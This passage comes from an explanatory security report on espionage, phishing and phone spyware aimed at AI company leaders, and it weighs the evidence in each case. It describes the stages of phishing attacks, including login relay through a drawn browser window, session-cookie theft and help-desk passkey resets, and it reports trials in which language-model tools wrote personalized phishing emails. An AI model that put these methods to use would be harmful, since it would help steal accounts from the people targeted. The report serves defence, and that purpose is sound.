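In an Austrian case that goes back further, a Vienna court convicted Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer, on May 20, 2026, of spying for Russia at Marsalek's behest (Murphy, 2026, *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds*). According to the indictment, Ott worked on Marsalek's orders from 2015 to 2022 (Brussels Signal, 2026, *Former Austrian intelligence officer convicted of spying for Russia*). Marsalek was at Wirecard for about five of those years. Ott maintains his innocence, and his conviction was still not final in November 2026.

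Marsalek's statements are poor evidence on their own. He boasted in a 2021 message that "we" had toppled the Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz. News.at's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Marsalek will Kurz "gestürzt" haben* (2026) reported that the files contained no independent proof of this, and that a British security expert thought Marsalek might be inflating his role. Germany's federal prosecutor is investigating him for espionage, but no court has tried him for it.

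| Claim | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Xu used false names and paid invitations to obtain aviation secrets | Proved at trial and upheld on appeal |
| Marsalek directed a spy ring for Russia after August 2020 | Prosecutors' case, which the judge's remarks support; Marsalek not tried |
| Ott spied for Russia on Marsalek's behalf while Marsalek was at Wirecard | Supported by a conviction that is not final |
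| Petlinsky recruited Marsalek in 2014 after an introduction by Zlobina | Journalists' allegation, which Petlinsky denies |

Marsalek therefore very likely worked for Russian intelligence after he fled, and fairly likely did so while he was still an executive. How it began is much less certain. He is also an odd model for an AI company's leaders, because prosecutors accuse him of a huge fraud. Someone hiding missing billions is unusually easy to pressure and has a strong reason to want friends in a country that won't extradite him. Better auditing might have removed him from his job years earlier, even if nobody had detected any intelligence ties.

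### Romantic approaches in Silicon Valley

In October 2025, *The Times* of London reported that Chinese and Russian services were using women posing as investors, researchers and romantic partners to spy on American technology workers. Many outlets repeated the story. The main named source was James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, according to Ynet's *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*. His firm sells risk assessments to American companies that invest in China.

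NDTV's *Spy Who Married a Techie* quotes Mulvenon as saying he was receiving an enormous number of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women. He can count the requests, but he can't tell from them who sent them, and ordinary fraudsters also use attractive profiles. As an adviser on Chinese risk, he might well interest Chinese intelligence for reasons that don't apply to a software engineer. The claim that some agents marry their targets and have children with them would need much better evidence. *Yes, Honey*, a more skeptical retelling by Wilkins, notes that *The Times* relied on "industry insiders".

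A related story, Euromaidan Press' *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists*, depends even more on one person. It repeats a *New York Post* interview with Alia Roza, who describes herself as a former Russian spy. Counting articles therefore overstates how many people supplied evidence.

Intelligence services have long used seduction, and they probably still do now that technology companies have become so valuable. These reports justify mentioning the risk in a security briefing, but they don't show how common it is. They also cover technology staff in general and include little about leaders. Treating every young Chinese woman at a conference as a suspect would insult many innocent people and miss agents who don't fit that profile, such as a middle-aged man from an investment fund.

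### Public cases at AI companies

There appears to be no public case of a foreign intelligence service recruiting a leader of a frontier AI company. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*, the US Department of Justice announced a conviction for economic espionage involving AI technology, but the defendant was an engineer.

The nearest case is the alleged bugging of an executive conference room at OpenAI. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The device was allegedly a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to Leavy's *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (2026).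 Prosecutors say he had communicated with a Saudi royal, and the FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

These are allegations, and prosecutors have not charged him with foreign espionage. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quoted a *Washington Post* report that the government had not said whether he acted alone or for a foreign state. If the allegation about the room is true, somebody thought executives' conversations were worth recording. But it would also weaken the case for cultivating executives, because an employee who can enter the room may learn what they say without befriending them.

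The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that no AI company leader has been recruited, because a successful operation would probably stay hidden. An unwitting source doesn't know there is anything to report and may have committed no crime. Former intelligence officials told reporters in 2018 that Silicon Valley firms often preferred to ignore spying rather than suffer bad press, according to Axios. Investigators may also wait before acting, as the FBI did for months while Zheng kept writing to Xu. Xu's campaign began in 2013, but he wasn't arrested until 2018 or convicted until 2021.

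A made-up example shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign service has recruited at least one frontier AI leader, and a 10 percent chance that the public would know by now if it had. Seeing no public case should lower the first estimate to

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent. If the chance of exposure were 50 percent, the estimate would fall to about 11 percent. The FBI's quick and public handling of the OpenAI arrest, which Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took as a sign of how high the stakes are, suggests that exposure isn't always slow. But a hidden recorder is a physical object that someone can find behind a television, and a friendship is much harder to find.

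A lack of public cases isn't evidence that intelligence services cultivate AI executives, but evidence of intent slightly supports the idea. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, recommends encouraging American case officers, who recruit and manage agents, to pursue AI-related targets aggressively. Someone in Beijing or Moscow has probably made the same recommendation, though an AI-related target could just as easily be an engineer as an executive.

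## Phishing aimed at leaders and sent in their names

Spear-phishing means sending deceptive messages written for a particular person or small group, usually to steal a login or install malicious software. An intelligence service can send an executive such a message in minutes, while befriending her may take years. An attacker can deceive the executive to get access to her messages and files, or use her name or real account to deceive somebody else.

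### TA419's false invitations

The most detailed recent example comes from the policy world around AI companies. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419. Proofpoint attributed the activity to China based on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by AsiaOne. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

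*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a China-linked group has tried to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. In February 2026 the group emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank in the name of a senior Anthropic employee. The email asked for feedback on the military's use of Anthropic's AI model Claude, a use that was being publicly debated at the time. From July 8 the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

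The July attempts went through several stages, and a defender had a different chance to stop them at each one.

The attackers first had to find out who works on AI policy and whose invitation those people would welcome. Most of this information is public, so no one can do much to stop attackers from finding it.

The first email contained no malicious link, so a filter that looks for such links would have found nothing. It invited the target to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", which didn't exist, or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls. The target could still stop the attack by checking with the supposed sender through another channel. Alex Engler, a former White House official, got an invitation in Parker's name and told Reuters that it felt slightly off. He asked others in the field and realized that it came from an impostor.

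Anyone who replied received a shortened link to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. A company can block suspicious sites at this point, but the group had put a test in front of the page to tell people from bots, which probably kept out some automated scanners.

When the target clicked on a document, a login window appeared. It was a picture of a Chrome window drawn inside the web page (Markovic 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). The usual advice to check the address bar is not much help here, because the attacker can draw that too. The page immediately passed whatever the target typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the password and the one-time code both worked. A hardware security key could have stopped the attack at this step.

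After a user logs in, Microsoft's servers give the browser a session cookie, a piece of data showing that the user has signed in. TA419's software was designed to capture this cookie and accept the "Keep me signed in" prompt so the group could stay in the account longer. Once attackers have the cookie, a company can only limit the damage, for example by noticing a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, ending the session, and restricting how much data each account can access.

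None of the reported targets was a leader of an AI company. Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting involved fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations, including experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The company thought this suggested an interest in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology. Proofpoint presumably sees only part of the world's email, so there may have been more targets, but this evidence doesn't show that executives were among them.

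The same method would suit attacks on AI company leaders. A policy head at an AI company gets genuine invitations to advisory committees, and her emails may reveal what the company wants from the same export rules. In the February email, a China-aligned group used an AI company employee's name as a disguise.

### The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff

An earlier campaign targeted an AI company more directly, but it too provides little evidence of interest in leaders. According to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, in May 2024 a group sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization, which Proofpoint did not name. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) later gave the company's own account of the SweetSpecter emails sent to its staff.

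The OpenAI and Proofpoint reports almost certainly describe the same campaign. Both mention an attachment called "some problems.zip" and use the name SweetSpecter for the group, and OpenAI credited Proofpoint for its picture of the email. The two reports should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

Opening the attached file would have displayed a list of plausible ChatGPT error messages while malware installed itself in the background. Malware like this gives the attacker control of a computer on which the employee has already signed in, so the attacker doesn't need a fake login page.

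OpenAI kept the emails out of corporate inboxes, but the group had also written to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover. OpenAI did not say what happened to those messages. The lack of filtering matters more for an outside director, who may do all her board work from a personal account.

Proofpoint noted that the sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". The attackers were therefore probably looking for people who understood the technology, and may have contacted some recipients only to reach those people. Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to obtain nonpublic information about generative AI, though it couldn't tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

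### Whether executives are deceived more often

Ivanti, which sells security products, reported from a late-2022 survey that leaders were about four times as likely as office workers to have been victims of phishing.

Executives may be easier to fool than other employees, but the fourfold difference could also arise because they receive more phishing emails, or more convincing ones. They may also be more likely to find out that they were fooled, since a security team has good reason to tell a chief executive that somebody has broken into her account. A survey that relies on people's memories can't separate these explanations.

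To separate them, a researcher would have to send similar emails to executives and other employees and count the clicks. The large recent trials took place at universities, so they don't provide this comparison for company leaders. Executives probably receive more tailored phishing than most staff, because attackers can easily find their names and their accounts are worth more. It is unknown how much more often they fall for it.

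### Trials of AI-written phishing

Writing a convincing personal email used to take a skilled person some time, which limited how many people an attacker could approach. Two trials published in 2026 tested whether AI removes that limit.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 participants in four groups for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. A tool built on language models researched recipients and wrote to them. Its profiles were accurate in 88 percent of cases, and its emails did as well as those written by human experts.

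Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, summarized what it found and wrote a message based on the summary, for about three cents per email. For comparison, a researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, five reading and two writing.

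| Kind of email | Clicks in the trial by Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in the trial by Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or control | 12% | About 4% |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |
| Personalized by a human | 54% | 24% |

In both trials, personalization made phishing much more effective, but the results differ on whether AI personalizes emails as well as a person does. The smaller trial had only about 25 people per group, so a single click moved the result by about four percentage points. In the larger one, 24 of the 99 human-written emails delivered drew a click, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 16 to 33 percent, which is well above 10 percent even at the low end.

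Czybik and colleagues used models they could run on their own machines, and they regard their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They had also warned all participants that a phishing exercise was coming, which may have lowered the rates. However, they arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, so the rates apply only to messages that get past a filter.

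People with a lot of public information about them clicked on only about 6 percent of the AI-personalized emails, compared with more than 12 percent for everyone else in that part of the trial. This is surprising, since more information should make it easier to write a convincing email. But it should not reassure famous chief executives much, because the model tended to stray from the facts when it had many to work with, and a better model or a patient intelligence officer might avoid that mistake.

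These rates become more alarming when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a spy writes to ten people around a chief executive, each of whom has a 24 percent chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is

1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.94,

or 94 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 65 percent. A click is not yet a stolen account, since the person still has to type in a password or open a file, but a company shouldn't plan on ten busy people all resisting.

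### Anti-phishing training

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 such exercises at an American university, covering 19,341 employees from June 2016 to February 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who hadn't. Most of that gap arose because some people are more prone to click. After adjusting for this, the study still found that clicking and seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

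One possible reason is that an employee who clicks, sees a friendly web page and goes back to work learns that clicking is harmless. Lesson pages that appealed to emotion or to simple rules of thumb, and that urged people to report suspicious emails, could largely remove the harmful effect. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a better result. Over 12 months of simulated phishing with immediate feedback, the share of employees who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, then averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter. The researchers randomized the groups but acknowledged that this did not rule out every other explanation. Both results can be true, because a whole workforce can improve over a year even if the lesson does little for the people who click.

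At least 35.5 percent of employees in that study still fell for an email at some point. During periods of hiring, new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but about a quarter of the successful deceptions. A newly appointed director might also be easier to deceive, since she doesn't yet know what a normal request from the company looks like.

Training is probably worthwhile because it encourages reporting, and one report can lead a security team to remove the same email from everyone else's inbox. But it can't be the main protection for a leader's account. In the example of ten people, halving each person's chance of clicking from 24 to 12 percent would still leave a 72 percent chance that somebody clicks.

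### Why a security key defeats a fake login page

Passwords and codes sent by text message are just text, so a person can type them into a fake login page, which can pass them on before the code expires.

Criminals now commonly sell this relaying as a service. Tycoon2FA, one kit for it, accounted for an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft (2026). After Microsoft disrupted the kit's infrastructure in March 2026, the number fell to 1.2 million in June. However, shutting down a criminal service would not have stopped TA419, which assembled its page from an open-source tool.

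A hardware security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When she registers it with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login, three things happen:

1. The site sends a random number as a challenge.
2. The browser tells the key the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The key signs the challenge with the secret number that belongs to that address, and the site checks the signature.

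The key has no secret number for a fake page's address, so the attacker gets nothing useful to relay. The attacker can't replace the address with the right one, because the signature would no longer match. The drawn Chrome window might fool the user, but the browser still uses the address of the site it actually opened. A passkey works in the same way but can be stored on a phone or laptop. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint recommended passkeys against TA419.

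In a study Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 76 percent of targeted attempts to take over accounts, and no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Google sells security keys, and people who choose to use one may be more careful than average, but the result is easy to believe because there is a direct explanation for why keys work.

### What a security key leaves open

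Okta, which sells login systems, thinks attackers still care most about getting around identity checks, even as they use AI more. Geller (2026) reports in *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* that attackers are also looking for ways past strong authentication. There are several ways to do this, none of which involves breaking the key.

An attacker can persuade someone to change how an account is protected. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026), people posing as the company's IT help desk have been calling employees' personal phones since May 2026 and urging them to "update" their passkeys immediately. The employee then follows a link to a fake sign-in page. Once inside the account, the attackers add their own login method and download files and email. A company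 can prevent much of this by disabling weaker login methods and requiring an existing key or an in-person check before anyone can add a new key.

Leaders are particularly likely to have this kind of weak spot. An executive who loses her key before a board meeting will want to get back into her account immediately, and the help desk will want to let her in. An assistant who can read the executive's mail also needs a key, since otherwise an attacker can phish the assistant instead.

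Malware lets attackers bypass the login. If the SweetSpecter attachment had run on an employee's laptop, the group could have watched the screen after the employee signed in. Malware may also copy a session cookie, which lets the attacker use the account from another device. Malware requires different defenses: prompt updates, blocks on unknown programs, short sessions, and monitoring for odd behavior. Some attacks on phones work without the owner clicking anything.

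BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute whose staff includes some of the researchers behind the university trial, recommends planning for personalized phishing to compromise some accounts. For a leader, this could mean keeping the board's security assessments out of her ordinary mailbox, so that an intruder can't read five years of them.

### Requests that seem to come from the top

A security key also doesn't protect against an email that appears to come from the chief executive and asks a subordinate to do something, because the subordinate can comply without logging in anywhere.

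Between August 3 and 5, 2026, criminals sent more than a million emails in the names of the recipients' own chief executives and other senior leaders, Microsoft (2026) reported. The emails told accounts payable staff to pay a bill of nearly $50,000. Below the supposed approval were a forged invoice from ServiceNow, a software company, and a forged conversation between the two companies' leaders. The conversation included the phrase "no need to copy me", which would keep the real chief executive from seeing a reply.

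Some of these requests are for information. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* describes a campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours. In one version, the senders posed as the chief executive or president to redirect salary payments. In the other, they posed as sales executives and asked for customers' contact details and reports on unpaid bills. A spy would want different information, such as a release schedule, but could ask for it in the same way.

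In 2025, hackers suspected of working for China posed as John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, in emails to people involved in trade negotiations, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). The recipients included government agencies, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. The case shows that spies find leaders' names useful, but because Moolenaar is a politician, it doesn't show how often they impersonate company executives.

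The best defense is to confirm the request through a second channel. Suppose a security manager gets an email from the chief executive asking him to send the latest list of unfixed weaknesses to an outside lawyer. He should call her on the number in the company directory, or walk over and ask her. He shouldn't call a number given in the email, or reply to it, because an attacker who controls her account will answer. An incoming call is much weaker confirmation, since AI can imitate a voice. Even an outgoing call may fail if the attacker also controls her phone.

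A second approver helps when the first person doesn't check the request or works for the attacker. If a convincing request fools one person in five, and two people judge it independently, it will fool both only one time in 25. This requires the second person to look at the original request and confirm it separately. If the second person approves it because the first already has, the chance of failure stays close to one in five.

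These checks take too long to apply to every email, so it makes more sense to require them for a short list of actions, such as making large payments, sending out sensitive documents, resetting a leader's login and relaxing a security rule. The leader also has to put up with the calls. If she snaps at an employee who phones to check that she sent a request, other employees probably won't phone.

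## Compromise of leaders' phones

An attacker who controls a chief executive's phone can do far more than fake her answer when a colleague calls to check a request.

### What an attacker gets from a phone

Messaging apps such as Signal encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it. But spyware, software that secretly collects data from a device, can copy the message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

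Spyware can collect much more than messages. *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a toolkit that also takes emails, passwords, contacts, photos and location history. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, can secretly turn on a phone's microphone and camera, according to *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

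The microphone matters most for people who work by conversation. An engineer's most valuable secrets may sit on servers that her phone can't reach, while a leader says and hears hers in meetings. The OpenAI employee accused of bugging a conference room allegedly had to hide a recorder behind a television, but with spyware the executive brings the microphone into the room herself. Compressed speech needs roughly 16,000 bits per second, so an hour's meeting takes up

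16,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 7,200,000 bytes,

or 7.2 megabytes. That is about the size of two or three photos, and few people would notice their phone sending it.

A phone's location data and contacts are also useful to spies. If a finance chief visits the same chip supplier three times in a week, a deal is probably close. A spy can use her contacts to decide whom to approach next and whose name to use. An attacker may also be able to read login codes or approve login requests on the phone. A separate hardware security key helps protect new logins, but not accounts already open on the phone.

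A zero-click attack can infect a phone without its owner doing anything. Mascellino (2026) reported one such infection, which came through Apple's messaging service, iMessage, in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade was also hacked with Pegasus spyware that year. These cases leave little doubt that phone spyware works, but the victims were involved in Serbian politics, not technology.

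### Interception in the telephone network

A spy can also listen to calls without touching either phone, by breaking into the companies that carry them. In 2024 the United States accused China of doing this at AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies, in a campaign called Salt Typhoon. According to the NBC News article *High-profile Americans' iPhones may have been targeted in hacking campaign*, the hackers intercepted calls and text messages, and their targets included both presidential campaigns.

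The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in November 2024 that the hackers had also stolen customers' call records. These list who called whom and when, which can be revealing even without the content of the calls. For example, if the heads of two rival companies suddenly call each other nine times in a weekend, they may be discussing a merger.

| What the attacker wants | Spyware on the phone | Interception in the network |
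|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls and text messages | Yes | Yes |
| Content of Signal messages and calls | Yes | No |
| Conversations near the phone | Yes | No |
| Stored photos, files and passwords | Yes | No |
| What the attacker must break into | Each phone | A phone company, which may expose many customers |

A leader can't detect or stop an intrusion at her phone company, but she can make the intrusion much less useful by moving sensitive conversations to an encrypted app. The FBI and CISA said that the people whose private communications the Salt Typhoon hackers obtained were mainly involved in government or politics, so the case is strong evidence that hacking phone companies works but weak evidence that China does it to spy on AI executives.

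### iVerify's Nickname findings

The closest public evidence of phone spyware at AI companies comes from iVerify, which sells phone security. In June 2025, iVerify (2025) reported suspicious signs on six of the nearly 50,000 iPhones it had examined. Four had crashed in an unusual way, and the other two showed what iVerify called clear signs of successful exploitation. The owners were affiliated with political campaigns, media organizations, governments and AI companies.

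Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.* mentions only one AI company. iVerify's full technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, lists "tech executives" among the phones' owners, but iVerify didn't say whether anyone from an AI company was an executive.

The crashes involved a feature that lets iPhone users share their name and photo with people they message. When a user changes either one, their phone sends a "Nickname Update", which a program on the recipient's phone processes. One part of that program could be reading a list of updates while another was changing it. The first part might then use memory that the program had already released, an error called a use-after-free. This error usually crashes the program, but a skilled attacker who controls what that memory now contains may be able to take the program over. Apple fixed the flaw by having the program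 send out a copy of the list that nothing else could change.

When a program crashes, the phone records the time, the software version, the type of error and the steps that led to it. These records showed iVerify that memory errors had occurred while phones were handling Nickname Updates. They couldn't show who had sent the updates, whether the sender meant any harm, or whether an attack had succeeded, since an attack may cause a crash whether or not it succeeds.

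So iVerify had to rely on circumstantial evidence. On one phone, several message folders changed about 20 seconds after the crash and were empty, and similar changes occurred about 80 days later. Spyware sometimes deletes its traces like this, but iVerify acknowledged that the owner might have deleted messages in bulk. It never found any spyware on the phones.

A senior European Union government official also received a threat notification from Apple about a month after their phone crashed. Apple describes these notifications as high-confidence alerts that someone has individually targeted the user, but says they are never certain. The notification is fairly good evidence that someone targeted the official's phone, but not that they used the Nickname flaw.

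iVerify also argued that the crashes were extremely rare and occurred only on the phones of likely targets. Its figures for the rarity disagree: 0.0001 percent of crash logs in the summary, less than 0.001 percent in the text of the full report and 0.0016 percent in the report's table. All of these are tiny, but ordinary bugs can be rare too.

The argument based on who owned the phones is better, but it depends on what share of iVerify's customers were likely targets. If the four crashes struck phones at random and 5 percent of the phones belonged to likely targets, the chance that all four crashes hit targets' phones would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If half the phones belonged to likely targets, it would be one in 16. iVerify says that most of its users are rank-and-file people, but it includes employees of technology companies and government agencies among them, and some of the affected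 people came from the same kinds of organization. Prominent people may also get more messages, which could make an accidental crash more likely.

Apple rejected the conclusion. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said field data from Apple's devices pointed to a "conventional software bug", according to SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals*. He also said iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence of an attack. Apple has data from many more phones than iVerify does, so it is better able to tell whether ordinary people had the same crash. But its statement didn't include the data, and Apple benefits commercially if iPhones seem safe, just as iVerify does if they seem vulnerable. NowSecure (2025) found iVerify's analysis credible, but NowSecure also sells phone security.

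iVerify itself claimed only moderate confidence that someone had tried to exploit the flaw, and moderate confidence that at least one phone was compromised. It thought circumstantial evidence might point to China, because all the victims had been Chinese targets before, had business that interested or opposed the Chinese Communist Party, or had campaigned against it. That is a fairly broad set of criteria, and many people at AI companies would meet the second one. The findings are a good reason to update phones, but a weak reason to believe that a foreign service has read an AI executive's messages.

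### Jeff Bezos's phone

The best-known allegation that an executive's phone was compromised involves Jeff Bezos and the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. In April 2018 Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post* and then Amazon's chief executive, exchanged phone numbers with the prince at a dinner in Los Angeles. On May 1 Bezos received a video file from the prince's WhatsApp account.

FTI Consulting, a firm working for Bezos, later examined the phone and concluded with "medium to high confidence" that spyware sent from the prince's account had compromised it. The main evidence was a jump in the data leaving the phone, from an average of about 430 kilobytes a day to 126 megabytes soon after the video arrived. In January 2020, two United Nations human rights experts called for an investigation. Saudi Arabia called the allegation absurd.

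Outside security researchers criticized FTI's forensic work. FTI found no spyware on the phone and failed to decrypt a file that came with the video, although researchers pointed out that the phone should contain the key. The jump in data is suspicious but has possible innocent explanations. For example, 42 three-megabyte photos would also total 126 megabytes.

People also linked the alleged hack to the *National Enquirer*, the tabloid that exposed Bezos's affair in January 2019, but its publisher said the tabloid's only source was the brother of the woman Bezos was seeing. The leak can therefore be explained without spyware, though the publisher's statement doesn't rule spyware out.

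The allegation is plausible but unproven. It also shows why advice to ignore messages from strangers isn't enough to protect leaders. Bezos had met the prince and had good reason to open a message from him. An AI company's chief executive raising money from a foreign government might have a similar contact in her phone.

### Whether attackers single out executives

Phone-security companies disagree somewhat about who gets attacked. Jamf's *Security 360* (2026) reported that attackers had especially targeted executives, politicians, activists and journalists in 2025. But iVerify concluded in November 2026 that the employees most likely to be hit resemble a limousine driver more than the CEO, according to *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026). iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' iPhones, and three in four of its detections that year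 involved criminals stealing logins and cryptocurrency.

One reason is that criminals now use methods that reach anybody. *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) describes spyware that attackers spread through online ads. iVerify also suggested that executives may be quicker to update their phones. Both companies sell protection, but iVerify's conclusion is perhaps more convenient for a company that wants to protect every employee's phone.

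Both could still be right, because there are so few leaders. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, including ten leaders, and each leader is 20 times as likely as any other employee to get spyware. Leaders would still make up only about 4 percent of the victims. The iVerify figures are good evidence against protecting only leaders, but weak evidence about a leader's own risk from a foreign intelligence service.

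### Updates, Lockdown Mode and memory tagging

Installing phone updates promptly is the easiest defense. In 2026, hackers whom the French security firm Sekoia linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service planted code on websites that their targets might visit. They also built a fake site for a luxury London hotel near government buildings, possibly to catch diplomats and other prominent guests. According to Antoniuk, the attacks used only flaws that Apple and Google had already fixed, so they would not have worked on fully updated phones.

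*Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) adds that Apple released the last of the iPhone fixes in February, about six months before the hackers compromised a web analytics service in late August. However, it could not confirm that Apple had fixed both flaws for phones still running iOS 16. An executive's old phone may therefore be a risk even with the newest software it can run.

Many people don't update their phones. iVerify (2026) estimated in March that up to 270 million devices still ran software vulnerable to DarkSword, one of the toolkits the Russian-linked hackers later used. Updates also can't stop an attack on a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. Kovacs (2026) reported in September that Apple had patched one such flaw, linked to an "extremely sophisticated attack," after Meta's security team alerted the company.

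Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting, gives attackers fewer programs to exploit by limiting what the phone accepts from outsiders. It blocks most types of message attachment, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days, according to *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* (Adorno, 2026). These limits are a nuisance for a leader who receives documents and calls from new people every day, and she may well turn the setting off the first time an important investor can't reach her.

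As of spring 2026, Lockdown Mode had a very good record. Apple said in March that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the setting on. According to *Apple says no iPhone in Lockdown Mode has ever been hacked*, Citizen Lab had confirmed two cases in which the setting blocked spyware. Google researchers had also found spyware that stopped its attack when it detected the setting, apparently to avoid leaving traces. Still, some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed, and if few people use Lockdown Mode, it has had few chances to fail.

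On November 3, 2026, the research team Calif posted a video that appeared to show it breaking into an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. The phone's user first accepted a malicious file over AirDrop, which sends files between nearby devices, so this was not a zero-click attack. Calif gave no technical details, and critics noted that someone could have faked the video or altered the phone before filming. Apple had not responded by November 8. If the video is genuine, Lockdown Mode can be breached, but that is no reason to turn it off.

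Newer phones also have protection against memory errors like the Nickname flaw. Apple introduced its version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The phone gives each block of memory a hidden tag, and a program can use the block only if it presents the same tag. When the program releases the block, the phone changes the tag. If the program later tries to use the block with the old tag, the phone stops the program. Apple reported that its researchers couldn't adapt earlier real-world spyware attacks to get around this protection, but the company was testing its own product. The protection also doesn't cover errors that don't involve memory.

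### US government advice for highly targeted people

CISA first published its advice for highly targeted people in December 2024, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions. It wrote the advice for senior people in government and politics, but company leaders can follow all of the main recommendations:

- Use end-to-end encrypted apps for messages and calls.
- Replace login codes sent by text message with security keys or passkeys.
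- Set a PIN with the phone company, which makes it harder for an impostor to take over the number.
- Install updates promptly, and use a recent phone that the manufacturer still supports.
- On an iPhone, turn on Lockdown Mode.

The first three mainly protect against interception and stolen accounts, and the last two against spyware. The National Security Agency has also advised restarting phones weekly, which can remove spyware that exists only in temporary memory. Restarting would do little against the Russian-linked campaign, which took data quickly and didn't try to stay on the phone.

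A leader who gets a threat notification from Apple should first check that it is real, since a fake one would make an effective phishing message. The *December 2025 DIS Newsletter* (2025) of the Indian Health Service, a US government health agency, recommends signing in to the Apple account directly and looking for the notice there. Apple sent real notifications to users in 110 countries in the summer of 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). In November, Smalley's *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (2026) reported on a round sent to users in 99 countries.

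The lack of a notification from Apple is little reassurance that a leader's phone is uninfected. Starks reports that iVerify saw no case in which Apple had notified the owner of a phone infected with the DarkSword or Coruna toolkit.

### Personal phones, relatives and assistants

A company can require updates and Lockdown Mode on the phones it manages, but often not on a leader's personal phone. If she carries both, spyware on the personal phone can still record her work meetings. An outside director may have only a personal phone. Companies can reduce the risk by giving directors a managed device for board work and keeping all phones out of the most sensitive meetings. Keeping phones out works even against undiscovered spyware, if everyone complies, including the chief executive.

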